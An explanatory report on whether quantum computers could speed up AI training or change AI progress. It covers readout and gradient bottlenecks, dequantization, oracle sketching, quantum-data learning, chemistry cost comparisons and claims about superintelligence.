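| The quantum solver alone, against a classical solver for the same equations | about 1,000 parameters | about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) |
| Loading and readout as well, against the same classical solver | about 10⁶ parameters | about 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) |
| The full training process, against ordinary gradient descent | above 10²⁰ parameters | above 10¹⁹ seconds |

The 1,000-parameter figure doesn't show that a quantum computer could train a model of that size faster. The classical solver in that comparison handles the enlarged system, whose size grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and nobody trains models that way. By the study's formula, ordinary gradient descent would finish the same 100 steps on 1,000 parameters in about three minutes.

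The number of runs needed for readout grows as the cube of the number of nonzero weights, r, divided by the square of the allowed error. For 100 nonzero weights and an error of 1%, that is 100³/0.01², or ten billion runs. Each run also takes longer when there are more nonzero weights, roughly in proportion to r², so the total time grows as r⁵ but only as the logarithm of the model's size.

Liu's test kept about 700,000 weights. Reading them out would take more than 10²¹ runs under the same formula, and billions even with the best possible readout method. Wolf and colleagues found that if a model keeps a tenth of its weights, the quantum method never catches up once readout is included. It has a chance only if r grows more slowly than the fifth root of the model's size. For a model with a trillion parameters, the fifth root is about 250, so nearly all of the trained model's weights would be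 zero.

### Why computing gradients removes the advantage

The numbers in the equations have to be computed before the quantum computer can solve the equations. These numbers include the gradient, which contains a slope for each parameter, so computing it takes time proportional to the number of parameters. The same is true of ordinary training, so on very large models the running times of the two methods grow at the same rate.

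The quantum method can still be faster by a fixed factor. In the Fraunhofer model, it computes one gradient for a window of 100 steps, while ordinary training computes 100. The speedup therefore can't exceed about a hundredfold, however fast the quantum solver becomes. A window of 1,000 steps would raise the limit to a thousandfold, but the solver in this study would take about 100 times longer, and the linearization error would have more time to grow.

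A compact rule that generates the equations on demand would avoid the problem. Some physical systems have such a rule because every part interacts with its neighbors in the same way. But a trained network's weights come from its data, and Wolf and colleagues know of no such rule for general dense networks.

### Which assumptions favor each side

Most of the study's assumptions favor the quantum computer. The study assumes that it completes a logical gate every ten nanoseconds, a thousand times faster than Gidney's design would allow for gates in sequence. It ignores the overhead of magic states and failed runs. It also ignores the work of computing the higher-order terms in the equations, although there are far more of them than there are slopes in the gradient. The quantum method returns only 100 weights, not the full set that ordinary training returns. The study compares the quantum computer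 with a single processor doing a billion operations a second, about a millionth of the speed of a modern AI chip.

Other assumptions favor the ordinary computer. Wolf and colleagues used an older quantum solver because it is the only one with a published estimate of this kind. Its running time grows with the square of the condition number and the inverse square of the allowed error. The running time of newer solvers grows in proportion to the condition number and only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks. With the study's values, and ignoring constants, a newer solver would make the quantum part roughly 400,000 times faster. Better readout methods might also help the quantum computer, and the study assumes it doesn't work in parallel.

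The better solver divides the break-even size by about 400,000, but the slower gates multiply it by 1,000, and comparing against one modern chip multiplies it by a million. These are the largest corrections, and by a rough estimate, together they would move break-even from 10²⁰ parameters to more than 10²³. Real training also uses thousands of chips at once. One language model mentioned in the study took about a million chip-hours but finished in 21 days.

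The figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude without changing the practical answer. Even 10²⁰ parameters is 100 million times as many as a trillion-parameter model has. A useful quantum method would have to avoid both reading out the weights and computing every gradient, and faster hardware would solve neither problem.

### A catalog of larger speedups

The compendium by Kammerlander and colleagues, published in October 2026, has no entry on training neural networks. Its contributors, who come from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, looked for problems where a quantum computer has a credible speedup of more than quadratic over the best known classical method. They would probably have included a method of this kind if any were close to working.

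| Problem in the compendium | Largest known speedup | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | more than any polynomial | large numbers without small factors |
| Linear equations | exponential | fast loading, small condition number, limited readout |
| Vibrating networks of masses and springs | exponential | a short rule must generate the masses and springs |
| Hidden patterns in noisy tables with three or more dimensions | quartic | the pattern is weak but still detectable |
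| Counting high-dimensional holes in data | more than any polynomial | the data has an enormous number of holes |

The list also includes simulating molecules and materials, certain optimization problems and several questions in number theory. Kammerlander and colleagues mention machine learning as a possible use of the linear solver, but warn that the conditions for an advantage are very limiting. They also say that the assumptions behind Carleman linearization, the step Liu's proposal depends on, often fail in practice.

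The search for hidden patterns comes closest to learning from data. Suppose a noisy table records how every group of three items behaves together, and a faint pattern runs through all of it. The best classical methods take about n^ℓ steps for n items, where ℓ is larger for fainter patterns. The quantum method takes about n^(ℓ/4) steps, plus an overhead that matters when ℓ is small. With 1,000 items and ℓ = 8, the classical methods take about 10²⁴ steps and the quantum method takes about a million, before the overhead. By the break-even formula, a quartic speedup could be practical.

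That advantage doesn't extend to ordinary two-dimensional tables, for which fast classical methods already exist. The theory assumes a simple kind of random noise, and real data may be less regular. Better classical algorithms can also shrink speedups of this size. For one related problem, a recent classical algorithm reduced the quantum advantage in time from quartic to quadratic when each measurement involves many variables.

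Counting holes in data could help analyze images or connections in the brain, but it has a similar weakness, because the quantum speedup is only quadratic if the data has few holes. Kammerlander and colleagues add that existing image recognition methods would be hard to improve on because they already have so much training data.

A missing entry doesn't prove that quantum training is impossible. The compendium is a selection that leaves out quadratic speedups, heuristic methods that couldn't be compared fairly with classical ones, and results that depend on an idealized "black box" nobody knows how to build. Its contributors wanted answers that can be checked efficiently. They also considered only running time, which excludes advantages in memory, including a recent one for processing large classical datasets. Still, many of them work for companies that build quantum computers or supply the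 industry, so they had good reason to include a credible speedup for training AI if they knew of one.

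## Which learning tasks can quantum computers provably do better?

Quantum computers provably need far less memory than ordinary computers to classify or summarize certain streams of data, and they can learn some properties of quantum states from far fewer copies. There is also good evidence that they can learn to generate patterns that ordinary computers can't. None of these results covers what large AI models do today. Algorithms for ordinary computers have also matched several earlier quantum methods that looked exponentially faster.

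### How a classical algorithm caught up

A film service can store its users' tastes in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. People tend to fall into a few types, so a small number of patterns, k, explains most of the table. Kerenidis and Prakash published a quantum algorithm that uses these patterns to recommend a film in time that grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. The best classical methods took time proportional to the number of users and films. The quantum algorithm was a strong candidate for an exponential speedup because it also included a way to load the data.

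Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, set out to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum algorithm for recommendations, but found one that does. Her main insight was that the data structure used to load data into the quantum computer is just as useful to an ordinary one. Suppose a user's row contains the ratings 3 and 4 for two films. The quantum computer loads the row as amplitudes 3/5 and 4/5, so a measurement gives the first film with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. An ordinary computer can use the same data structure to pick films at random with those probabilities.

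Such samples can replace long calculations. To compare the rows (3, 4) and (1, 2), a computer would normally multiply matching entries and add the results, giving 3 + 8 = 11. It can instead sample one position, divide the second row's entry there by the first row's, and multiply by 25, the sum of the first row's squares. The first position gives 8.33 and the second gives 12.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these average exactly 11. For rows with millions of entries, averaging a modest number of samples gives a good estimate without reading the rest.

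Tang's algorithm samples a few important rows, works out the main patterns from them, and estimates how well each pattern fits the user. It then draws a film from the mixture. Its running time hardly depends on the size of the table, but grows as roughly the 12th power of the number of patterns, k, which is a trillion for ten patterns. Tang considered it impractical in that form, but it showed that the quantum speedup wasn't exponential. Researchers soon found similar classical algorithms for other quantum methods, a process they call dequantization.

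A smaller quantum advantage remains. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) measures it using ρ, a number whose square roughly counts the independent patterns in the data. On well-behaved systems of linear equations, the quantum algorithms need about ρ lookups and the best classical ones need about ρ⁴. If ρ is 100, that is about 100 lookups compared with 100 million. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof that classical algorithms can't do substantially better in the worst case. In the hardest cases, the data table has about ρ⁴ entries, so a classical algorithm has to read nearly the whole table.

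A fourth-power advantage is large enough to matter even on slow quantum hardware. But the comparison counts only lookups, not the resources needed to build a memory that a quantum computer can query in superposition. It's still unclear how to build one efficiently with error correction.

### Variational circuits and vanishing gradients

Variational circuits are the closest quantum counterpart to neural networks. They have adjustable settings, usually angles that control how far each gate rotates a qubit. The quantum computer runs the circuit many times, and an ordinary computer scores the results and adjusts the angles. The circuits can be short, so researchers hoped they would be useful even without error correction.

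Quantum circuits with adjustable gates become harder to train as they gain qubits. Suppose each of n qubits starts at 0, a gate rotates it by its own angle, and the score is the chance that every qubit is measured as 0. For one qubit with angle θ, the chance is cos²(θ/2), which averages one half over all angles. For n qubits these chances multiply, so random starting angles give an average score of 1/2ⁿ. With 50 qubits, that is about one success in 10¹⁵ runs. At a million runs a second, the first success would take about 36 years on average, and until then the results would give no indication of which way to turn the angles. Researchers call a region where the score is this flat a barren plateau.

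Scoring each qubit separately and averaging the results solves the problem in this example, because the slopes then shrink only in proportion to 1/n. But an ordinary computer could calculate each qubit's result on its own, so using a quantum computer gives no advantage.

*Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in many commonly used circuits. Barren plateaus arise because the space of possible quantum states grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Circuits that provably avoid them tend to confine the problem to a small part of that space, which an ordinary computer can also simulate. The simulation may need some initial measurements from a quantum device, so quantum computers could still be essential for collecting data.

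Later work on quantum convolutional networks, which borrow their structure from image-recognition networks, supports this argument. Tomašev and colleagues report that these networks avoid exponentially vanishing gradients, but that ordinary computers given suitable measurements of the data can effectively simulate them.

The argument goes case by case, so exceptions are possible, and a generative model from 2025 appears to be one. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a way around the problem for large error-corrected machines. A quantum computer could run an exact copy of a classical neural network, with extra quantum operations that do nothing at first. Training could then adjust those operations, starting from a model that already works. The quantum network would be at least as capable as the original, but it would run far more slowly than the original does on an ordinary chip. Nobody knows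 whether the extra operations would improve it.

### Quantum oracle sketching

Most quantum learning algorithms need to look up many pieces of data in superposition, through an operation called an oracle, but real data arrives as ordinary records, one at a time. A quantum memory could hold all the records, but correcting its errors might take so many ordinary processors that they could solve the original problem.

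*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) describes quantum oracle sketching, a method that avoids storing the records by using each sample for one small operation and then discarding it.

Suppose a data set labels each of four items yes or no, and the algorithm needs an oracle that flips the sign of every "yes" item's amplitude. Samples arrive at random, and each time a "yes" item arrives, the machine rotates its amplitude by 0.18 degrees. After 4,000 samples, each item has appeared about 1,000 times, so the "yes" amplitudes have rotated about 180 degrees, which is a sign flip. If a "yes" item appeared 1,027 times, its amplitude would have rotated about 185 degrees. Using more samples and smaller rotations makes the oracle more accurate.

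These random operations don't scramble the quantum state as random operations normally would, because the turns for different items act on different amplitudes and their errors don't compound. With N items and M samples, the error is about N/M, compared with about N²/M for random operations in general.

A full algorithm usually queries the oracle many times. Each query needs fresh samples, and the more queries there are, the more accurate each must be. For N items, Q queries with a total error of ε therefore take about NQ²/ε samples. With a million items, 100 queries and a total error of 10%, that is around 100 billion samples, ignoring constant factors. Zhao and colleagues prove that the dependence on Q² is unavoidable.

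They also developed a readout method that preserves plus and minus signs, which a classifier needs. The measurements produce a small classical model that can label any number of new items, provided each has only a few nonzero features.

### The classification theorem

The classifier in the theorem is simple. It gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of an item's features, and chooses a label based on whether the total is positive or negative. For film reviews, the features could be words, with a positive weight for "superb" and a negative one for "dull".

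Suppose there are N labeled items with D features. Zhao and colleagues prove that a quantum computer whose size is polynomial in log D can learn to classify new items from roughly N samples, up to logarithmic factors. No classical machine with memory of order D^c, for any c below 1, can do the same with that many samples, even with unlimited computing time. The classical machine therefore needs almost one unit of memory per feature. Similar theorems cover solving linear equations and dimension reduction, which summarizes many features by a few numbers.

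The theorem applies only when each item has few nonzero features, the equations for the weights are not too sensitive to small errors, and a new item does not lie too close to the boundary between the labels.

The proof relies on the limited memory of a small machine. It spreads useful information across batches of N samples, so a machine has to combine each batch with the next. A classical machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits between batches, so after M samples it has gathered at most about S × M/N useful bits. If the task takes C classical lookups, S must be at least CN/M. A quantum computer that needs Q lookups uses about NQ² samples, so a classical machine with that many samples needs at least C/Q² bits of memory. In the problem behind the theorem, Q stays constant while C grows almost as fast as N.

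A quantum computer could therefore have a memory advantage on any task where it reduces the number of lookups by more than a quadratic factor. Zhao and colleagues suggest revisiting recommendation systems for this reason. The fourth-power gap that Chakrabarti and colleagues proved looks large enough, although the two results assume different kinds of access to the data.

This advantage, unlike that of Shor's algorithm, doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as factoring being hard for ordinary computers. But it is a worst-case guarantee. For their proof, Zhao and colleagues constructed data sets that defeat small classical machines, and ordinary data could be much easier.

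### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the advantage might hold on ordinary data by comparing methods on film reviews from the Internet Movie Database and on measurements of gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells. The main tasks were to tell positive reviews from negative ones and to find the combination of genes that varies most across the cells, which helps separate cell types.

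Fewer than 60 logical qubits were enough. If one qubit counts as one stored number, the quantum machine was about a million times smaller than classical methods that store the whole data set, and about ten thousand times smaller than the classical streaming methods tested, which, like the quantum machine, discard each sample after use. Two newer streaming methods that track the most informative features raised accuracy by up to seven percentage points at intermediate sizes but didn't close the gap.

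The number of qubits is small because it grows with the logarithm of the data's size. For 50,000 reviews and 100,000 different words, with at most 10,000 nonzero entries in any row or column, the researchers' formula gives 53 qubits. Doubling all three numbers would add only three qubits.

The researchers calculated these results on an ordinary computer, without running a quantum computer or simulating the full circuits. The quantum method provably reaches the exact solution if it has enough samples, so they computed that solution directly and counted the qubits the method would need. The ten-thousandfold figure also deserves some caution. For the film reviews, the researchers say that streaming methods need more than 10,000 stored numbers to match the quantum result, but 10,000 is only about 170 times 60. The gap could be much smaller if slightly lower accuracy is acceptable.

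A separate study, *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026), tested the method on DNA. The task was to match each of 32 sequences with another descended from the same parent, using the frequencies of four-letter fragments. In simulation, 8,192 samples, about half the number of fragments in the data, gave 99% accuracy. However, the size of the circuits was a problem. For a smaller data set that needed only nine qubits, 1,024 samples produced a circuit with 398,000 two-qubit gates, even after repeated operations were merged. With one error per thousand gates, each run would contain about 400 errors.

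Current quantum computers generally can't accept a stream of new data during a run, so Markidis also had to prepare the circuits in advance, which gives up the memory advantage.

### What saving memory is worth

The advantage is in memory, and ordinary memory is cheap. A classical computer with a million times as many stored numbers as the quantum computer has logical qubits would hold 60 million numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 240 megabytes and fit easily on a phone. The quantum computer's 60 logical qubits would need about 80,000 physical qubits at the ratio in Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048. It would also need ordinary computers for error correction, whose memory isn't included in the comparison.

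The quantum method still has to process every sample, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice.

The classical method could be much faster. Classical streaming methods settled within tens of passes through the data, while a simple estimate from Zhao and colleagues suggests that the quantum method could need around 100 million passes. For 50,000 reviews, that is five trillion samples. If each sample took 20 gates at ten microseconds per gate, the run would last about 32 years. The researchers warn that such estimates may be far too high, because a classifier can choose the right label without calculating its weights precisely. They leave the number of samples out of their claims about real data.

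The method makes more sense when there is too much data to store. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI* gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data an hour and keeps perhaps one in 100,000 events. Zhao and colleagues also prove that when the data keeps changing but the underlying rule stays the same, a small classical machine can need more samples than any polynomial in the size of the problem, so the quantum computer would save time as well as memory.

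Speed is still an obstacle. One petabyte an hour is about 280,000 bytes every microsecond, far more than a quantum computer could process one small operation at a time. Many of the operations can be done in any order, so running them in parallel might help, but would take more qubits. For now, the theorem matters more as a proof of what quantum memory can do than as a reason to replace ordinary memory.

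### Learning from quantum data

The data can also be quantum from the start. A sensor or experiment might deliver unmeasured qubits, which a quantum computer could process before measurement destroys most of their information.

Experimenters normally measure one copy of a quantum state at a time and average the results. Altman (2022), in *Learning from memories of quantum states*, notes that this is rarely a serious problem. For some properties, though, this method needs exponentially many copies. For example, a qubit can have two properties where measuring either one disturbs the other. With two copies of the qubit, an experimenter can multiply the two copies' values for each property and measure both products, because the disturbances cancel. Averaging these products gives the size of each property but not its sign. A system of many qubits has exponentially many such properties, and joint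 measurements can estimate them all from far fewer copies than one-at-a-time measurements need.

No amount of classical computing can make up for this difference, because the single-copy measurements don't contain the missing information. In practice, it is hard to move quantum states from an experiment into a quantum computer without damaging them. Tomašev and colleagues also say it's unclear which real problems would benefit from the exponential savings.

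Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, asked whether such an advantage would hold on today's imperfect hardware. In their task, each quantum state contains every possible bit string, with a hidden plus or minus sign on each string's amplitude. A fixed rule pairs the strings, and the learner discovers this rule from training examples. Given a new state, the learner must name a pair and say whether the two signs match.

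A quantum learner can do this with one copy. If the rule pairs strings that differ only in the last bit, the learner applies a Hadamard gate to the last qubit. The two amplitudes interfere, so the qubit measures 0 if their signs match and 1 if they differ. Measuring the other qubits shows which pair was compared. Other rules need a few extra gates first, to map each pair to strings that differ only in the last bit.

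The classical baseline is a learner that must choose its measurements before it knows the rule. Danaci and colleagues gave it unlimited computing power and tried several strategies, including machine learning and a method tailored to the structure of these states. The tailored method needs roughly n × 2ⁿ copies of an n-qubit state. At one copy per microsecond, that would take about nine hours for 30 qubits and 1.4 years for 40, even without noise.

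With realistic noise, in the cases where the quantum learner kept an advantage, classical strategies needed anywhere from hours to thousands of years to come within one percentage point of it. Noise sometimes widened the gap because it hurt the classical strategies more. But the quantum learner wasn't very accurate either. For 30 qubits, with one common type of noise affecting 5% of them and a rule involving half of them, it would be right about 60% of the time even with a perfect measurement circuit, compared with 50% for guessing.

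The team simulated circuits of up to 22 qubits and extrapolated to larger ones, so the result is a prediction that still has to be tested by experiment. They describe the task as contrived, and chose it because earlier work had proved an exponential advantage without noise.

### Generative quantum models

A generative model learns from examples and then produces new ones like them. Quantum computers seem well suited to this because measuring a quantum state gives a random result. Experiments with random circuits have produced samples that researchers think ordinary computers can't produce efficiently. But the properties that make the distributions of these samples hard to simulate also seem to make them hard to learn.

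In 2025 Huang and colleagues found a family of models that avoids this conflict. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the models take in and produce ordinary data. A quantum computer can train and run them efficiently, but the same samples are hard for an ordinary computer to produce. The result is the strongest argument against the idea that any trainable quantum model must be easy to simulate.

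It shows that such distributions exist, but not that anyone needs to learn them. Tomašev and colleagues say that there is still a substantial gap to practical applications, and that it's an open question whether any natural data set follows a simple quantum pattern. One of them, Jarrod McClean, also worked on the 2025 result and on oracle sketching, so he is expressing this caution despite having an interest in the methods succeeding.

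### How close these tasks are to what large AI models do

Linear classification resembles only the last step of a large language model, where the model scores each possible next word by adding up weighted features. That step typically uses several thousand features, which an ordinary chip can store easily. Most of the memory holds the billions of weights in the layers that compute those features, and the theorem doesn't cover learning those weights. The lead researcher on oracle sketching says in the Quantum Frontiers article that the results don't yet imply that the method is immediately useful for large language models.

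Generative quantum models resemble language models more closely, since both sample from a learned distribution. But existing language models already learn human writing well, and there is no evidence that human writing contains patterns only a quantum computer could reproduce. Quantum data is better suited to AI models in chemistry and materials science, where the systems they study are quantum.

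Tomašev and colleagues imagine a more direct combination, in which a module with fewer than 300 logical qubits records everything that passes through a language model. Users could ask the module only certain questions, a limited number of times. It couldn't replace the model's ordinary memory of a conversation, because measuring 300 qubits gives at most 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text.

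## Would quantum computing make AI progress faster or change its character?

Quantum computing would probably have very little effect on the overall pace of AI progress. Its most useful contribution would be accurate data about molecules and materials, but classical methods, including AI, already produce some of that data. An AI system with access to a quantum computer would gain a few new abilities, and people would find it somewhat harder to check what it was doing.

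### Four inputs to AI progress

AI improves through more computing power, better algorithms, more or better data, and the work of researchers.

No known quantum method would speed up the training of large models. In *Quantum Computing*, an analysis written for philanthropists, Sevilla expects any gain to resemble extra computing power. Programmers would send one step of a program to the quantum machine and get an answer back, without designing AI differently. His reason is that most research on quantum algorithms looks for faster ways to do what ordinary computers already do.

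A quantum computer could also help with algorithms by making a neglected method practical. Neural networks existed for decades before graphics chips made it practical to train large ones. Sevilla asks whether quantum computers could do the same for models that need samples from complicated probability distributions, which ordinary computers produce slowly. It's unclear whether such models would rival neural networks. Quantum research can also lead to better classical algorithms without quantum hardware, as it did with Tang's recommendation algorithm.

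Quantum simulations and sensors could supply data. Quantum computers would contribute less to research labor, because they can't choose experiments or write code. They would save researchers time only on the questions they answer faster.

Amdahl's law, a formula from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, limits the gain from speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

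1 / (1 − p + p/s)

If a quantum computer did a tenth of the work instantly, the whole would run only 1.11 times faster. Doing that tenth ten times faster would already give a speedup of 1.10, so a better quantum computer would add almost nothing. To double the overall speed, at least half the work would have to be suitable for a quantum computer.

For a large language model, the share of work suited to quantum computing is close to zero at present, but it could be much higher in a specialized field. If a chemistry project spent 80% of its time on simulations to produce training data, instant simulation would make the project five times faster. Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same work, so it leaves out a further benefit: chemists with fast, accurate simulations would run many more of them and attempt projects they now rule out.

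### From simulated molecules to better AI

Quantum simulation might help engineers find better materials for computer chips, which would give AI more computing power. But engineers would still have to make the material, test it, fit it into a manufacturing process and build the factory. Suppose the whole process takes 12 years, from first idea to working data center, and simulation takes two of them. Instant simulation would shorten it to 10 years. If the quantum computer arrived in 2035, the chips would be running in data centers in 2045, long after the dates most current forecasts give for automated AI research. Sevilla is also unsure whether quantum computing is a better way to improve chips than other hardware research.

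Quantum computers would help sooner by producing training data, because developers could use each result as soon as the machine produced it. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, compare a quantum computer to a laboratory that researchers can program. AI models in chemistry often learn from calculated energies and forces, so errors in those calculations limit the models' accuracy. Experiments can't always supply the data needed. The paper gives the example of fusion fuel just before ignition, which reaches pressures like those in Jupiter's core for a few trillionths to billionths of a second. It estimates that one second of such data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

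Molecules are hard to simulate because their electrons can occupy the available positions, called orbitals, in so many ways. The usual test case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulfur and carbon atoms that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The standard model of FeMoco has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which allows more than 10³⁵ arrangements. A quantum computer could represent them all with 152 logical qubits, though it would need more to run the calculation.

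A quantum computer finds the lowest energy by starting from an approximate state and applying phase estimation, the method that the quantum linear solver uses to find eigenvalues. The chance of getting the lowest energy equals the overlap between the approximate state and the true lowest-energy state. With an overlap of 5%, it would take about 20 runs on average. Ordinary computers usually supply the approximate state, so better classical chemistry methods can reduce the number of quantum runs needed.

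### Ordinary computers may solve these problems first

FeMoco long served as an example of a molecule that classical computers could not simulate. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated its lowest energy to about one kilocalorie per mole, the accuracy chemists usually want. They realized that the molecule has many competing states but each is fairly simple. The atoms' magnetic directions can combine in 35 ways, and the electrons can then settle in at least 78,750 configurations. The team ranked candidates with hundreds of calculations that took little compute and used more accurate methods only on the best.

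The result depends on extrapolation. The lowest energy that one of the main methods reached directly was 8.76 kilocalories per mole above the final estimate, though a second method with different weaknesses provided a check. Neither method uses AI, so classical chemistry methods can handle problems proposed as targets for quantum computers even without AI.

*The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of using quantum and ordinary computers for calculations on seven chemical systems, including FeMoco. It prices the quantum computer at $7,000 an hour, the current rate for reserving a 36-qubit machine. That price is optimistic, since these calculations would need millions of physical qubits. Ordinary computers were still cheaper for six of the seven systems.

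For FeMoco, the answer depends on how much certainty the chemist wants. The table applies the team's prices to the workloads they report.

| FeMoco calculation | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computer with 6 to 16 million physical qubits | 1.38 days | $232,000 |
| The team's classical method, extrapolated to the target accuracy | 0.6 to 9.7 million core-hours | $24,000 to $401,000 |
| QiankunNet, a neural network, with a random-sampling method | 1.4 million core-hours | $56,000 |
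| Classical calculation of a strict upper limit close to the estimated energy | 4.1 billion core-hours | $168 million |

The costs are only roughly comparable, because processor cores differ and the calculations don't all provide the same guarantee. Still, the neural network's run would cost about a quarter as much as the quantum one. The quantum computer's advantage is large only if chemists require the strict limit. It would also finish in 1.38 days. By the team's extrapolations, an ordinary cluster would need about 17,000 to 294,000 cores to match that speed.

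A molecule's size is a poor guide to where quantum computers will beat classical ones. To compete, a quantum computer would have to cost less than about $170 an hour for an iron-sulfur cluster with 36 orbitals, but less than 11 cents an hour for a ruthenium catalyst with 100 orbitals. Koh and colleagues therefore distrust forecasts based mainly on size. One such forecast, *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (2025), predicts that quantum computers will overtake the most accurate classical methods within about ten years, while many other classical methods will stay ahead for at least twenty.

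Some algorithms designed for quantum computers also work well on classical ones. In *Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry*, Harper and Ryabinkin (2025) ran one on classical processors to predict the energies of light-emitting compounds, and its predictions matched experiments better than those of leading classical methods. They found that classical computers can handle such systems up to about 200 logical qubits.

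AI and quantum hardware can also each do part of the same calculation. In *Transformer refined quantum sampling for strongly correlated electronic structure* (2026), a quantum processor samples important arrangements of electrons, and QiankunNet, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), corrects the noise and adds missing arrangements. Researchers at the quantum computing company IonQ trained a transformer on measurements from a quantum computer. *Accelerating Quantum-Classical Auxiliary-Field Quantum Monte Carlo with Shadow-Trained Neural Quantum States* (Provazza, Knitter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the estimated classical computation needed to study a nickel reaction by about 99%. It also removed errors from hardware noise that had made earlier results badly wrong. The saving is relative to the company's earlier hybrid method, so it doesn't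 show an advantage over the best purely classical method.

Training an AI model on quantum chemistry results would require data on many molecules. If each took as much time and money as FeMoco, 10,000 molecules would take one quantum computer 38 years and cost $2.3 billion. The smallest system Koh and colleagues priced takes only about half an hour on a quantum computer, but costs around $3,400, compared with about $22 for the classical calculation. Castaldo and Reiher (2026) argue in *Utility-scale quantum computational chemistry* that, to be of real value, quantum computers will have to handle routine calculations on arbitrary molecules as well as a few hard ones. For AI, the best early use of quantum computers may be to produce a few very accurate results that correct a much larger set of cheap ones.

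### The abilities that Spiropulu and Neven expect

Spiropulu and Neven predict that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by its hundredth anniversary, in the 2050s. Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company, so both have an interest in this prediction. The abilities they list for Quantum AI are specific enough to compare with published algorithms.

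| Expected ability | Published support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solving hard mathematical problems | Shor's algorithm and others | Only problems with special structure |
| Better answers to optimization problems | Grover's algorithm; a newer method called decoded quantum interferometry | More than a quadratic speedup only on very specific problems |
| Winning at chess or Go | Quantum search through possible moves | Classical programs already skip most moves |
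| Simulating nature | Algorithms for molecules, materials and their changes over time | Strong classical competition, especially for molecules at rest |
| More sensitive instruments | Proofs and small experiments with quantum data | Moving fragile states from sensor to computer |
| Coordination without messages | Experiments with entangled qubits | Ordinary messages are usually good enough |
| Cheaper training of neural networks | Algorithms that assume a quantum memory | Nobody knows how to build that memory efficiently with error correction |
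| Less memory and communication | Proofs for certain tasks | No demonstration on training a large model |

Simulating change over time has the best prospects. Atomic nuclei in a molecule act like small magnets, and how strongly one affects another depends partly on the distance between them. A quantum computer can calculate the signal that a proposed molecular shape should produce, and researchers can compare it with the signal they measure. Google and the University of California, Berkeley, have used this approach on small organic molecules. If it worked on proteins, it could provide structures that are hard to measure with existing methods, such as those of proteins attached to cell membranes. AI systems that predict protein structure could then learn from these structures.

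Entanglement, a link between qubits that makes their measurement results correlate in ways ordinary objects can't match, can help AI agents coordinate without communicating. Suppose two players in separate rooms each receive a random bit and must answer with a bit of their own. They win if their answers match, except when both received 1, in which case they win if their answers differ. Without communicating, they can win at most 75% of the time, or about 85% if they share entangled qubits. Strictly speaking, this is a new ability, but two AI agents that can send each other a message would win every time. Entanglement helps only when there is no time for a message, as in some trades on distant stock exchanges.

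The case for using quantum computers to play games is weak. A quantum search of a game tree with N final positions takes about √N steps. Chess programs already skip lines of play that can't affect the decision, which at best also leaves about √N positions, and an ordinary chip evaluates each one far faster than a quantum computer would.

Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge many of these limits and say nobody knows yet whether the theoretical advantages of quantum machine learning will matter in practice. Their best reply to skeptics is that machine learning advances mostly by trial and error. Neural networks turned out to work far better than theory could explain, and researchers can't test quantum versions properly until they have large quantum computers. That is a good reason to run the tests, but not to expect a particular result.

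Their broader argument is that the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations that physics allows. But a powerful operation can still be useless for most tasks or require too many resources. Orzel, at the other extreme, advises people to stop listening to anyone who calls quantum computing the key to AI. He is probably right about general AI progress, but quantum data could still matter a great deal to AI in chemistry or physics. Military uses that combine quantum technology with AI are also mostly conceptual or at an early stage, according to *Entangled Frontiers* (2026) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

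### Does superintelligence need quantum computers?

The idea that quantum computers could lead to superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field, goes back to the 1990s. *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) traces it partly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) mentions quantum computing only once, in a note that says "maybe quantum computing" might matter in the longer term. His argument depends on ordinary chips becoming fast enough to match the brain, and he assumes that quantum effects play no important part in human thinking.

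Grabowska and Gunia argue that quantum computers offer no clear path to superintelligence. They start from the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Alan Turing proved that no such machine can solve certain problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. Quantum computers can't solve these problems either, because an ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computer if it has enough time and memory. Some writers have hoped otherwise because describing a qubit's amplitudes exactly can take infinitely many digits, but measurement can't reveal those digits.

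That is correct, but it doesn't show that quantum computers are irrelevant to superintelligence, because speed can matter even if no new problem becomes solvable. In principle, a computer from the 1950s with enough memory could have trained a modern AI model, but at 10,000 operations a second, it would have needed about 300 trillion years to complete one of today's largest training runs. Bostrom himself describes a "weak superintelligence" that has human abilities but thinks much faster.

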